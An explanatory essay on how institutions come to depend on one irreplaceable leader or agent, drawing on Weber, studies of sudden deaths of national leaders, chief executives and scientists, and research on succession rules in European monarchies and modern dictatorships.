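# Leaders and Tools That Cannot Easily Be Replaced: How Reliance on One Capable Agent Makes Institutions Fragile, and How They Are Designed Against It

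## What it means to depend on one agent

An institution depends on one agent when it relies on a single person, organisation or machine for work that nobody else is ready to take over. How much it depends on that agent often becomes clear only when the agent is absent. The political scientist Anthony King compares two such absences in his essay for *On Political Leadership*, by Brown, Keohane and colleagues (2016). In June 1953 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, had a stroke that partly paralysed him, and he spent about eight weeks recovering at his country house. A senior colleague, R. A. Butler, took charge of the Cabinet, ministers went on running their departments, and government continued much as before. In 1981 a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan about two months into his first term. Before surgery, Reagan could have signed a declaration temporarily passing his powers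 to the vice president, as the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows, but nobody asked him to. His administration had made no contingency plans, and three White House aides ended up in effective control.

A *key agent* is a person, organisation, program or AI model that an institution relies on and cannot readily replace. The *replacement gap* is how much worse the institution performs with the best available substitute than with the key agent, and the *replacement time* is the time until a substitute performs as well as the key agent did. A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone stops the whole system, such as the only copy of the key to a company's funds, without which the company cannot make payments. Most key agents are not single points of failure. A company whose chief executive dies, for example, usually keeps trading, though perhaps less well.

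Risk managers call dependence on one person key-person risk. The Open Risk Manual's entry *Key Person Risk* treats it as a form of concentration risk, like a bank lending too much to one borrower, and lists two triggers: the person leaves, or stays but stops behaving as agreed.

If an institution runs smoothly while the agent it relies on is absent, that is weak evidence that the agent would be easy to replace. President Dwight Eisenhower had a heart attack in 1955 and a stroke in 1957, and the US government coped both times. King credits this partly to Eisenhower's committee system and partly to luck, since no difficult decision had to be made in either period.

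### How an agent becomes hard to replace

Some agents are hard to replace because they are very good. Just as often, something has happened to the alternatives.

The simplest cause of dependence is knowledge that only one agent has, such as why a program contains a strange exception, or which customer expects a phone call before the invoice. Job titles are a poor guide to who has it. An adviser quoted in FM magazine's *How to manage key-person risk* recommends watching and interviewing people to find out how the work is done in practice, rather than how the organisation intended it to be done. Dependence on such knowledge is also the easiest kind to reduce, at least where someone can write the knowledge down or learn it by sitting beside the person who has it.

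Authority is harder to copy. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, divided legitimate authority into three pure types by why people obey. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to impersonal rules, and to an official only within the powers of the office. Under traditional authority, they owe it to whoever occupies a position that custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular leader because they believe in his exceptional heroism, holiness or example. Weber was concerned with how followers regard the leader, and left open whether he deserves it.

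Legal authority outlasts the official who holds it. Weber observed in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1978) that once an office exists, a vacancy always leads to a new appointment, and that officials owe their loyalty to the purpose of the office. The leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman draws a present-day contrast between the United States, which has a mechanism for replacing its president, and Russia, where it is unclear who would replace the president.

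Charismatic authority has no such provision, so it either ends with the leader or turns into something else, a change that Weber called routinization. The followers want their community to last. The leader's staff want it more, because they would like a secure income and an ordinary family life. When the leader disappears they have to find a successor, and Weber listed six ways of doing so:

- they search for a person who bears certain signs, as in the choice of a Dalai Lama;
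- they consult an oracle or draw lots;
- the old leader names someone;
- the leader's staff identify the right person;
- the quality passes to a relative by descent;
- a ritual confers it, as when a church consecrates a priest.

The last route can attach charisma to the office, so that a priest's powers no longer depend on his personal qualities. All six routes shift some authority from the person to a rule or procedure. They also allow the original quality to be lost. Weber noted that a hereditary monarch may have no personal charisma at all.

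Other agents matter because they hold together people who have few ties to one another. An OUPblog essay on succession gives the example of Alexander the Great, whose empire broke up in fighting among his generals. A successor can inherit a list of contacts, but those contacts have no particular reason to trust the successor or each other.

Leaders may also remove their rivals, or never train any. An autocrat benefits from an heir strong enough to take over smoothly, but an heir that strong may seize power early. *Last step to the throne* analyses this trade-off with game theory. In the model in *Successor's Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015), rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them. Succession can also suffer when leaders have no fear of a coup. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *Why Do the Best Leaders Fail at the Most Important Job?*, argues that strong leaders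 in business and sport as well as politics tend to stay too long and hollow out the organisations beneath them.

Finally, alternatives fall out of use. Suppose a clinic moves its records from paper to a computer system. For a year or two the staff could go back to paper if they had to. After ten years the forms are out of date and few people on any shift have ever filled one in. The replacement gap has widened because the substitute has decayed, even if the computer system hasn't improved. Nobody decided that this should happen, so it may go unnoticed.

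### Power and skill

Weber's six solutions all settle whom people will obey, but they don't ensure that person can do the job. Samo Burja, who writes on how institutions rise and decay, bases his account of succession on the distinction between a *power handover*, which passes on the authority of a position, and a *skill handover*, which passes on the ability to use it well. Either can succeed without the other. An heir can take a throne without knowing how to govern, and a deputy who has spent ten years learning a business can lose the top job to someone else and take the skill to a competitor.

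Burja's distinction is conceptual, and he did not derive it from a sample of successions. It fits less well in many small organisations, such as church congregations, whose members share enough beliefs and habits that the leader's skill matters less. Where leadership does matter, the distinction helps an investigator know what to look for, though real cases can be hard to classify. Bob Iger ran Disney from 2005 to 2020, when Bob Chapek, the head of its theme parks, replaced him. Chapek did badly, and Iger returned in 2022. That looks like a failure to pass on skill, but Thompson cites *New York Times* reporting that Iger repeatedly undermined Chapek, which would mean that power had not fully passed either. The pandemic also hit cinemas and theme parks in the same period. Thompson chose his other cases, which run from Marcus Aurelius to the American football coach Bill Belichick, because those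 successions failed too, so they illustrate the problem well but do not show how common it is.

Some firms plan for the two tasks separately. Fortune (2026) reports that the best-performing family businesses treated the old chief executive's exit as its own project, with a structured transfer of institutional knowledge and a phased transfer of roles. Good planning may have helped these firms perform well, or firms that are already doing well may have the time to plan.

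### What the dependence costs

The most visible harm comes when the agent dies, leaves or breaks, and work stops or gets worse until a substitute catches up. Researchers have measured this by studying leaders who died suddenly.

A key agent can harm an institution without leaving it. *Hold-up* means exploiting one's own irreplaceability to extract better terms or escape correction. Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, could neither control nor dismiss his finance minister, Gordon Brown. According to King, Brown's standing with the financial markets and Labour Party members made sacking him too risky. Brown used his position to thwart Blair and eventually to take his job. Although Brown was formally the subordinate, his leverage resembled what Weber called power based on a monopoly, the ability to dictate terms without any right to command. An institution may discover such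 leverage only when it tries to act against the agent, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 when it dismissed its chief executive and had him back within days.

Relying on one agent can also leave its errors uncorrected. The agent may be loyal and hard-working but wrong, while everyone who might say so lacks the standing or the information to overrule it. King's example is Neville Chamberlain, who on becoming prime minister in 1937 wrote of his relief at no longer having to "convert someone else first" before acting on his ideas. In his dealings with Hitler, he relied on a small circle that agreed with him and sidelined the Foreign Office, whose head doubted that appeasement could work. The case is an imperfect fit because Chamberlain was replaceable and lost office in 1940, but it shows how long an error can last when a leader hears no objections. If the institution also believes it cannot manage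 without the leader, it loses the last resort of dismissal.

The distinction matters for design because a remedy for one harm may do nothing for another. A trained deputy shortens an interruption and weakens hold-up by making the threat to dismiss the leader believable. But if the deputy thinks exactly as the leader does, the same errors will continue.

Interruption is the easiest of the three to put a number on:

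expected yearly loss = chance of losing the agent in a year × monthly loss × months to replace it

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of losing its key agent, loses $1 million for every month without an equal substitute, and needs six months to find one. Its expected loss is 0.10 × $1 million × 6, or $0.6 million a year. If the firm hires a deputy for $0.2 million a year who cuts the delay to one month, the expected loss falls to $0.1 million. That saves $0.5 million a year, or $0.3 million after the deputy's salary. The firm breaks even at a 4% yearly chance of loss, and below that the deputy costs more than the firm saves.

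The 10% chance is roughly realistic. About 12% of large US corporations appoint a new chief executive each year, according to Geelen and Hajda (2026). Many of those changes are planned, so the chance of an unplanned loss must be lower. The monthly loss is harder to estimate and rarely stays constant, and the case for the deputy is sensitive to it. If a newcomer closes the gap steadily over the six months, the average shortfall is half a million a month and the expected loss is only $0.3 million a year. On the same assumption, the deputy saves $0.25 million, barely more than the salary, and the break-even chance rises to 8%.

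The deputy doesn't have to be as good as the leader. The adviser in FM magazine compares the role to a theatre understudy, who may be less talented than the lead but is good enough for the show to go on. In the formula, an understudy reduces the monthly loss rather than the number of months. One who covers 80% of the gap from the first day brings the original $0.6 million down to $0.12 million, which is almost as good as full replacement within a month.

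An average can also mislead. The firm in the example loses an average of $0.6 million a year, but in most years it loses nothing, and about once in ten years it loses $6 million, which could bankrupt it if it holds $3 million in reserve. BDO's *Criticality Is Not Risk* makes the related point that a supplier that is very unlikely to fail may still be one whose failure halts the business for days. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size hides this, so a small institution has reason to consider the size separately.

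### The case for concentration

Still, giving the work to whoever does it best is often efficient. The best agent produces more, improves with practice and doesn't have to spend time coordinating with a second agent. Spare capacity costs money every year, including the nine years in ten when nobody needs it. In the example above, the key agent is worth $1 million a month more than the substitute. If the firm gave half the work to the substitute to keep someone in practice, it would give up $0.5 million a month, or $6 million a year, to guard against an expected loss of $0.6 million. The gap would narrow as the substitute gained practice, and this calculation leaves out hold-up and error. Even so, an institution that relies on one agent may have judged the costs correctly.

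Weber makes a political version of the argument in *Economy and Society*. He credits the great reforms of American city government to elected mayors who appointed their own officials, a method he calls "caesarist". The method was technically efficient because the leader could choose highly qualified subordinates without regard to tradition or any other obstacle, which a leader who must bargain over every appointment cannot do.

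King argues instead that a country does well to be "leader proofed", meaning that its institutions make it difficult, though not impossible, for a strong leader to gain power, and that good government does not depend on having one. He reviews the American presidents and British prime ministers of 1935 to 2015, and counts as strong those who concentrated power in their own hands, dominated policy and party, and took the big decisions themselves. By this definition, the strong presidents were Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and George W. Bush. He ranks Nixon and Bush among the least satisfactory modern presidents and calls Johnson's record mixed because of Vietnam. Of the five strong prime ministers, he rates the wartime Churchill and Margaret Thatcher as successes and Chamberlain and Edward Heath as failures, and he thinks history will remember Blair mostly for Iraq. He concludes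 that strength and success are weakly related, if at all. His model is Switzerland, where a prominent banker could not recall the name of the head of government. He also wants countries to arrange in advance how to replace a leader who falls ill.

Nine leaders are a small sample, and King graded both their strength and their success himself, already knowing the outcomes. Strong leaders may also come to power more often in bad times, which would worsen their record regardless of their merits. Switzerland is rich and peaceful for many reasons. King's argument is more convincing as a claim about risk: strong leaders produce more varied results, and a country that depends on them has to accept the bad ones along with the good. He grants that strong leaders are sometimes essential, citing the United States in the Great Depression and Britain in 1940.

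The two positions are closer than they look. The mayors Weber described controlled their staff freely, but voters could replace them at the next election. The city could therefore concentrate the work in one person and still keep a way to replace that person.

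## Sudden deaths of national leaders, chief executives and scientists

Ideally, a researcher would measure how much an institution depends on its leader by comparing its performance with and without that leader while everything else stays the same. Ordinary changes of leader rarely allow this, because boards dismiss chief executives when profits fall and voters tend to keep presidents when the economy is booming. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates that when a country's growth is one percentage point lower, the chance that its leader changes that year is half a percentage point higher. If growth then recovers, the new leader may have caused the recovery, or the slump may have ended on its own.

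When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing usually has nothing to do with how the institution was performing, so economists call such deaths natural experiments. If performance changes more than usual after the death, the change of leader is the likely cause.

### National leaders and economic growth

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied this idea to 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. During those years 105 national leaders died in office, not counting those killed during coups. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinated leaders, since an assassination may be a symptom of trouble in the country. Of the other 77, who died from illness or accident, 62 had sufficient growth data, but five of those died too soon after another leader in the same country to be studied separately. Heart disease was the most common cause of the 57 deaths they studied.

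For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the average over the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 through luck alone. In simplified form, their test statistic is:

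J = average over all deaths of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/5)

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. Jones and Olken obtained 1.312, meaning that changes in growth had 31% more variance around a leader's death than normal. They then attributed the excess to differences in quality between the leader who died and the successor. If the quality of one leader says nothing about the quality of the next, the effect of one standard deviation in leader quality is:

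σ × √((J − 1) ÷ 5)

With σ at about 6 percentage points, this comes to 6 × √(0.312 ÷ 5), or roughly 1.5 points of growth a year. A leader one standard deviation above average is better than about five in six of the others. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years would leave a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise be.

The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, a J this high would occur about 6% of the time. For a second test, which ranks the change at each death among the changes in the same country's other years, the corresponding probability is 1.7%. Both results are stronger among the 47 leaders who had held office for at least two years, as one would expect if leaders need time to have an effect. When Jones and Olken moved the comparison five or six years earlier, to dates when no leader had died, J fell to slightly below 1. They also could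 not predict the deaths from earlier growth.

Their result measures how far growth varies with the person in charge, not whether a country usually suffers when its leader dies. J is calculated from the square of each change in growth, so a rise of three percentage points counts as much as a fall of three. The average change across the 57 deaths was −0.10 percentage points, which is practically nothing. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and faced a guerrilla insurgency. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4% a year under a successor who turned towards free markets and peace. Machel plainly mattered, but the replacement gap was the opposite of the one an institution usually fears, because growth was higher under his successor.

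Most of the effect came from autocracies. Across Jones and Olken's 29 deaths of autocrats, J was 1.621, and a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 leaders of democracies, J was 1.000, the value expected if leaders had no effect. Among autocrats, the change was clearest where there were no political parties, although that group had only nine deaths. Inflation also shifted after autocrats died, which suggests that they had controlled monetary policy themselves. These patterns fit Weber's view that individuals have more influence where rules and officials constrain them less. With only 22 deaths, however, the test could miss a moderate effect in democracies, and growth is hard for any politician to change.

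### Which leaders made the difference

Even if leaders matter this much, it is hard to tell which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings used data from 1951 to 2014 to estimate the individual contributions to economic growth of 646 leaders who had served at least three years. For 602 of them (93%), they could not distinguish the leader's contribution from zero.

They started with average growth during each leader's time in office and subtracted the region's growth over the same years. They then subtracted part of the country's growth under its other leaders, to allow for advantages such as geography that no leader created. Finally, they shrank the remainder towards zero, by more for leaders with short terms and for countries with erratic growth, where luck explains more of the record.

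Luck has a large effect on average growth during a leader's term. In Easterly and Pennings's data, reasons unconnected with the leader make annual growth vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Over a five-year term, this can easily move the average by 2 points in either direction (4.6 ÷ √5), while the standard deviation in quality between leaders is only 1.33 points. They also simulated leaders whose true quality they knew. Judging these leaders by raw growth gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that every leader was average gave an error of 1.5, and the best available method reduced it only to 1.3.

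Some famous leaders pass the test. Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980, has the largest positive contribution. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, does not pass, because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under most other leaders. Individual names deserve some caution, though. Dwight Eisenhower is on the list of significantly bad leaders partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing quickly at the time. The list also often changes when Easterly and Pennings use a different source of growth data.

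As Easterly and Pennings say, none of this contradicts Jones and Olken's main finding. Easterly and Pennings' estimate of how much leaders differ, 1.33 points, is close to the earlier 1.5. But their estimate attributes to a leader anything that lasted as long as the leader did, so it doesn't cleanly confirm the finding. For instance, Emilio Medici scores well for the "Brazilian Miracle" of the early 1970s, which is often credited to his finance minister. The contrast between regimes is less well supported. Leader quality varies somewhat more in autocracies (1.35 points) than in established democracies (1.04), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

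In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) examined whether autocrats raise or lower growth, which the J statistic does not show. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they compared the numbers of autocrats with unusually high and unusually low growth with the numbers expected by chance. Autocrats with high growth were no more common than chance predicts, but those with low growth were significantly more common. Growth under the apparently successful autocrats was much the same as before they took power, while growth fell under the unsuccessful ones.

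This does not contradict the finding that autocrats matter, but it suggests that their influence is mostly harmful. The evidence is weaker than a study of deaths in one respect, because autocrats do not take power at random moments. A coup or civil war can bring a ruler to office and also depress growth for years. Rizio and Skali also describe a 2017 draft by Easterly and Pennings as concluding that leaders are unimportant for growth. The 2020 version makes the narrower claim that good and bad leaders exist but are hard to identify. A country may therefore depend heavily on its ruler even if nobody can tell from the growth figures whether it would do better with someone else.

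### Chief executives in hospital and chief executives who die

Hospital stays let researchers study a chief executive's absence without replacement, because the same person usually returns after a few weeks. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 and compared each firm's performance while its chief executive was in hospital with its performance under the same person at other times. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes the firms as small and medium-sized.

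A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. People stay away from work for much longer than they stay in hospital, which may help explain the size of the effect. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, compared with seven days for those who were not hospitalised. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect. The effect of a chief executive's stay was greater in family firms and in firms with no board, where more decisions presumably waited for one person.

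Illness may not be as random as a plane crash, and Bennedsen and colleagues tested several ways in which it could mislead them:

- Trouble at the firm might make its chief executive ill. They repeated the analysis using only diagnoses that medical research does not link to stress.
- Chief executives might put off treatment until business is slow. They looked separately at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would wait.
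- Executives of thriving firms might hurry back to work, which would make short stays look harmless. They replaced the actual length of stay with a prediction based on how often that condition leads to a long stay across Denmark.

The results held each time. The firms were also more likely to replace their chief executive after a hospital stay, but profitability fell even at those that kept the same one.

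*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) identified 449 chief executives of listed US firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around the announcement of a sudden death, the firm's share price fell by an average of about 1% relative to what the market would predict, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect varied widely between firms. A tenth lost at least 13% of their value, and another tenth gained at least 11%. These price changes in effect reflected how shareholders compared the dead executive with the expected successor, whom they often preferred.

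The reaction depended on who had died and on the firm:

| Chief executives who died suddenly | Average four-day share price reaction |
|---|---|
| Aged under 59 | −3.4% |
| Aged over 65 | +4.4% |
| Younger founders | −5.9% |
| Older founders | +7.0% |
| In the smallest third of firms | −6.7% |
| In the largest third of firms | +1.6% |
| In firms listed for six years or less | −4.0% |
| In firms listed for longer | +0.7% |

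Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which might exaggerate the importance of chief executives, so Jenter and colleagues followed the firms for three years. Those with the worst share price reactions went bankrupt, left the stock exchange or closed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms. Those with the best reactions did so 5.7 points less often. Average profitability barely changed, as Fee, Hadlock and Pierce had also found in an earlier study of 109 deaths. The larger sample shows that gains at some firms had cancelled out losses at others, as with the national leaders, so the small average change is not good evidence that US listed firms depend little on their chief executives.

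The Danish average is negative partly because a hospital stay takes the chief executive away without putting anyone better in the job. Firm size seems to matter too. Jenter and colleagues cite studies of startups in Norway and the United States in which an entrepreneur's death badly damaged the firm's growth and chances of survival. They also cite Sauvagnat and Schivardi, who found that an executive's death harmed the performance of Italian firms only where the local labour market was thin. This fits the idea that the replacement gap depends as much on the available substitutes as on the person lost. An earlier working paper by the Danish team, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010), found that firms did worse after the death of a chief executive or a chief executive's close relative, but not after the death of a board member.

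### Scientists and their successors

Studies of scientists' deaths can separate the effect on a leader's colleagues from the effect on the field. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, identified by criteria such as research funding, citations and prizes. Of these, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The study excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, which left 112.

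They then followed the dead scientists' co-authors at US medical schools, using 5,267 pairs of a dead scientist and a co-author. Because researchers' output rises and falls over a career anyway, they matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author was still alive. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% relative to the matched scientists' and did not recover.

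Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the fall came from losing a source of ideas that the collaborators could not replace. It was steeper for those who worked on topics similar to the star's and for collaborators of the most cited stars. Those who had worked with the star most closely and recently did not suffer much more than the others, as would be expected if the main loss were help with current projects. Nor was the fall steeper when the star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, as would be expected if the main loss were an influential friend.

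The field as a whole fared differently. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Their title, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. They used keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts to map the small subfields in which each scientist had recently published, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

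After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put this increase at 8.6% on average. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and were not the star's established rivals. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

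Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such prominent figures, since most of the new entry followed the deaths of especially accomplished scientists. The stars themselves do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. However, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

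A field can therefore gain from a loss that hurts the people closest to it. The same scientist may have given co-authors, who averaged 47 in the earlier study, ideas they could not get elsewhere, while leading everyone else to work on something different. Citations measure the gain imperfectly, since a paper can be cited often because its subject has become fashionable. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where a few huge teams dominate.

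### Slow dependence and expected deaths

A death shows how an institution copes with losing someone, but not how it came to rely on that person. These studies compare leaders with their successors, and leaders often influence who succeeds them. Suppose a ruler spends twenty years removing every capable rival and then dies. The economy shrinks under a feeble successor, and comparing growth before and after the death makes the ruler look talented. The studies can also understate a leader's importance if the leader declined slowly and deputies had already taken over the work. The death then changes little, even if the institution depended on that leader completely ten years earlier.

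Lasting changes are also hard to credit to a leader. If a leader permanently improves a country's institutions, growth stays high under the successor, so the leader's death appears to have made no difference. Easterly and Pennings concede that their own method has a similar weakness and would underestimate the contribution of someone like Nelson Mandela.

Sudden deaths provide little evidence of hold-up, because an agent who has died can no longer bargain or resist dismissal. The rise in share prices when older founders die may be some evidence of it. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders are harder to remove, which would keep bad ones in office longer, but the executive and firm characteristics they measured together explain only a small part of the share price reactions.

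Many of the deaths also came with some warning. Jones and Olken needed deaths whose timing was unrelated to the economy, but the deaths did not have to be unexpected. Their sample includes Mao Zedong, who died with Parkinson's disease, and Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, who died after surgery for prostate cancer at the end of 33 years in power. About half of the 452 scientists died after a long illness. Warning gives an institution time to prepare, but the institution can also spend months under someone too ill to work.

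Jenter and colleagues separately analysed the 297 chief executives whose deaths were not sudden. Where they could date the start of the illness, the executive died or left a median of 137 days later. They found no unusual changes in profitability after these deaths, either on average or in how widely the firms differed. The firms may have used the time to arrange a smooth handover, or the illness may have harmed them before the executive died. Jenter and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

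## Monarchies and dictatorships that name a successor

A firm that learns its chief executive is dying can name a replacement and begin the handover. For a king or dictator, naming a successor can be dangerous, because no board or electorate above him can make the successor wait. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain why naming nobody is also dangerous.

Suppose a ruler has no heir. His generals, ministers and great landowners support him because he shares the proceeds of power with them. Most want this to continue, since a fight for the throne is risky and the winner will probably get rid of the other contenders. But as the ruler ages they expect a fight, and unless they know whom to unite behind, they can only prepare for it. One of them may even attempt a coup while the ruler is alive, because success would make him the obvious person for the others to follow.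 Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem.

When a ruler names an heir, his supporters know whom to back next and can hope that the heir will go on rewarding them. But the heir takes power as soon as the ruler is gone, which gives him a motive to remove the ruler. People who expect to serve under the heir also have reason to do him favours now, which gives him the means. The political scientist John Herz described this *crown-prince problem* in 1952.

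Rulers have good reason to watch the people close to them. Most departures of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 broke constitutional rules, and in more than two-thirds of those cases members of the ruling elite organised the removal, according to research by Milan Svolik that Kokkonen and Sundell cite.

Heirs are also in danger. Among the men named to succeed Mao Zedong in China, Liu Shaoqi died in prison and Lin Biao died in a plane crash, according to the magazine Prospect. *Last step to the throne* models the relationship between ruler and heir, and in the model a clash is most likely in the middle of that relationship. The ruler becomes less tolerant as the heir gains power, but a ruler near the end of his life has little reason to replace the heir.

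### Why an eldest son can afford to wait

Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that *primogeniture*, the rule that a ruler's eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is usually a generation younger than the ruler, so he can expect a long reign without fighting for it.

An heir's age can greatly change his incentive to attempt a coup. Suppose the ruler is 45, everyone lives to 60, and an heir who attempts a coup and fails is killed. A son of 20 who waits will reign from 35 to 60, or 25 years. A successful coup today would give him 40 years, so attempting one increases his expected reign only if the chance of success is above 25 ÷ 40, or about 63%. A brother of 42 will reign for three years if he waits, compared with 18 if he seizes the throne now, so he needs only a chance above 3 ÷ 18, or about 17%.

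The heir must also believe that he will become ruler. If the son thinks there is an even chance that his father will choose someone else, waiting is worth only 12.5 years to him, and the threshold falls to about 31%. This uncertainty is a weakness of systems in which rulers pick their own heirs. Kokkonen and Sundell note that monarchs who had this right often delayed the choice or changed their minds, and that doubt over whom the English king had appointed led to the Norman invasion of 1066.

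When birth order determines succession, a father cannot easily revoke his son's claim, which makes it safer for the son to wait for the throne. But the father also cannot replace a son who becomes a threat, so *Last step to the throne* concludes that a fixed order of succession could make conflict more likely.

### European monarchs from 1000 to 1800

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Besides primogeniture, they studied elective monarchy, in which the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family, and agnatic seniority, in which the throne went to the ruler's eldest brother before any of his sons. Agnatic seniority was found mainly in Slavic states such as early Poland and Kiev.

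| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Share whose son succeeded them | 56% | 25% | 22% |

Primogeniture spread over these eight centuries, so some of the difference could be due to European politics becoming calmer in general. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore estimated a sitting monarch's risk of losing the throne, adjusting for when he came to power. The risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and 63% lower once they also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

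Another possibility is that kings imposed primogeniture only when they were already too strong to depose. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs only with others of the same state, which removes any lasting advantage one state had over another. This comparison relies on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The risk of being deposed was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, and it was highest under agnatic seniority. Parliaments had seemed to protect monarchs in comparisons between states, but they made no clear difference in this one.

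This is fairly strong evidence, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a dynasty could have adopted primogeniture just after crushing its rivals. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if at least one heir had come to power under it and kept the throne for a year, so laws that failed at once don't appear in the figures. But the results were much the same when they used long-standing practice instead of law.

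The evidence on age is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost their thrones as those succeeded by sons. But a brother who overthrows the king often becomes his successor, whereas an outsider who does so usually keeps the king's son from succeeding. The comparison would therefore show a difference even if brothers and sons were equally willing to wait for the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that identifying the successor after the event risks this kind of bias.

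A king's brothers were possible rivals, but they could also be allies against the nobility. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, studied family size in 27 European monarchies and found that relatives lowered a monarch's risk of deposition. Female relatives reduced the threat from both inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly reduced it from outside.

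Primogeniture may not have been the only way to make a monarch's rule secure. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018) compares more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs over the same eight centuries and disputes the common view that European rulers were exceptionally stable.

### What birth order costs

The main drawback of primogeniture is that the eldest son may be bad at ruling. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that people had risked having "children, monstrosities, or imbeciles" as rulers to avoid disputes over who would make a good king. Primogeniture makes succession dependable but doesn't test the heir's skill. It does identify him early, so he can spend years learning to rule.

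The other systems put more weight on ability, especially in war. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book on 27 monarchies, notes that election and inheritance by brothers tended to produce adult kings who were better prepared for battle.

Kokkonen and Sundell found signs that this mattered. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, but in later centuries they deposed fewer. Within a given state, primogeniture at first raised the risk of a foreign deposition and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. They suggest that inexperienced kings weakened the army in the short run, while domestic stability strengthened the state in the long run. If so, nobles who resisted primogeniture may have judged their own interests correctly, since it would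 have put them at greater risk and helped only their distant descendants.

States that used primogeniture also survived more often. Of the 19 that used it throughout their existence, ten were still independent in 1800, eight had joined other states peacefully, and one, Mallorca, had been conquered by a foreign power. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority disappeared, nine of them by conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative. Geography is a plausible alternative explanation, because most of the nine conquered states, including Serbia, Wallachia and Kiev, lay in the path of Ottoman or Mongol armies.

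A secure monarch may still govern badly. Kings under primogeniture reigned about nine years longer on average than elected kings. A longer reign benefits the country if the alternative is civil war, but does serious harm if the king is incompetent and nobody can remove him. The later book also associates primogeniture with fewer civil wars during successions, so ordinary people gained something from it. The figures don't show whether this gain outweighed the harm done by incompetent kings.

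### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

In *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, a study of autocratic successions from 1946 to 2015, Anne Meng found that hereditary succession was extremely rare and that having a ruling party did little to predict a peaceful transition. Other political scientists have argued that parties help, because they have procedures for choosing leaders.

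Most of the remaining absolute monarchies do not use primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell studied the 44 monarchs who took the throne in nine absolute monarchies from 1900 onwards. No monarch lost the throne in the three states with primogeniture, Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, while each of the other six had at least one deposition. This matches the medieval pattern, but nine countries are too few to separate the effect of primogeniture from other differences between them.

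Many dictatorships do have a *succession rule*, fixed in advance, that determines who takes over when the leader is gone. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators who accept such rules face fewer coup attempts. Their explanation resembles Tullock's. Some members of the elite can expect to rise under the rules, so they have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. Their reluctance makes it harder for anyone else to organise a coup.

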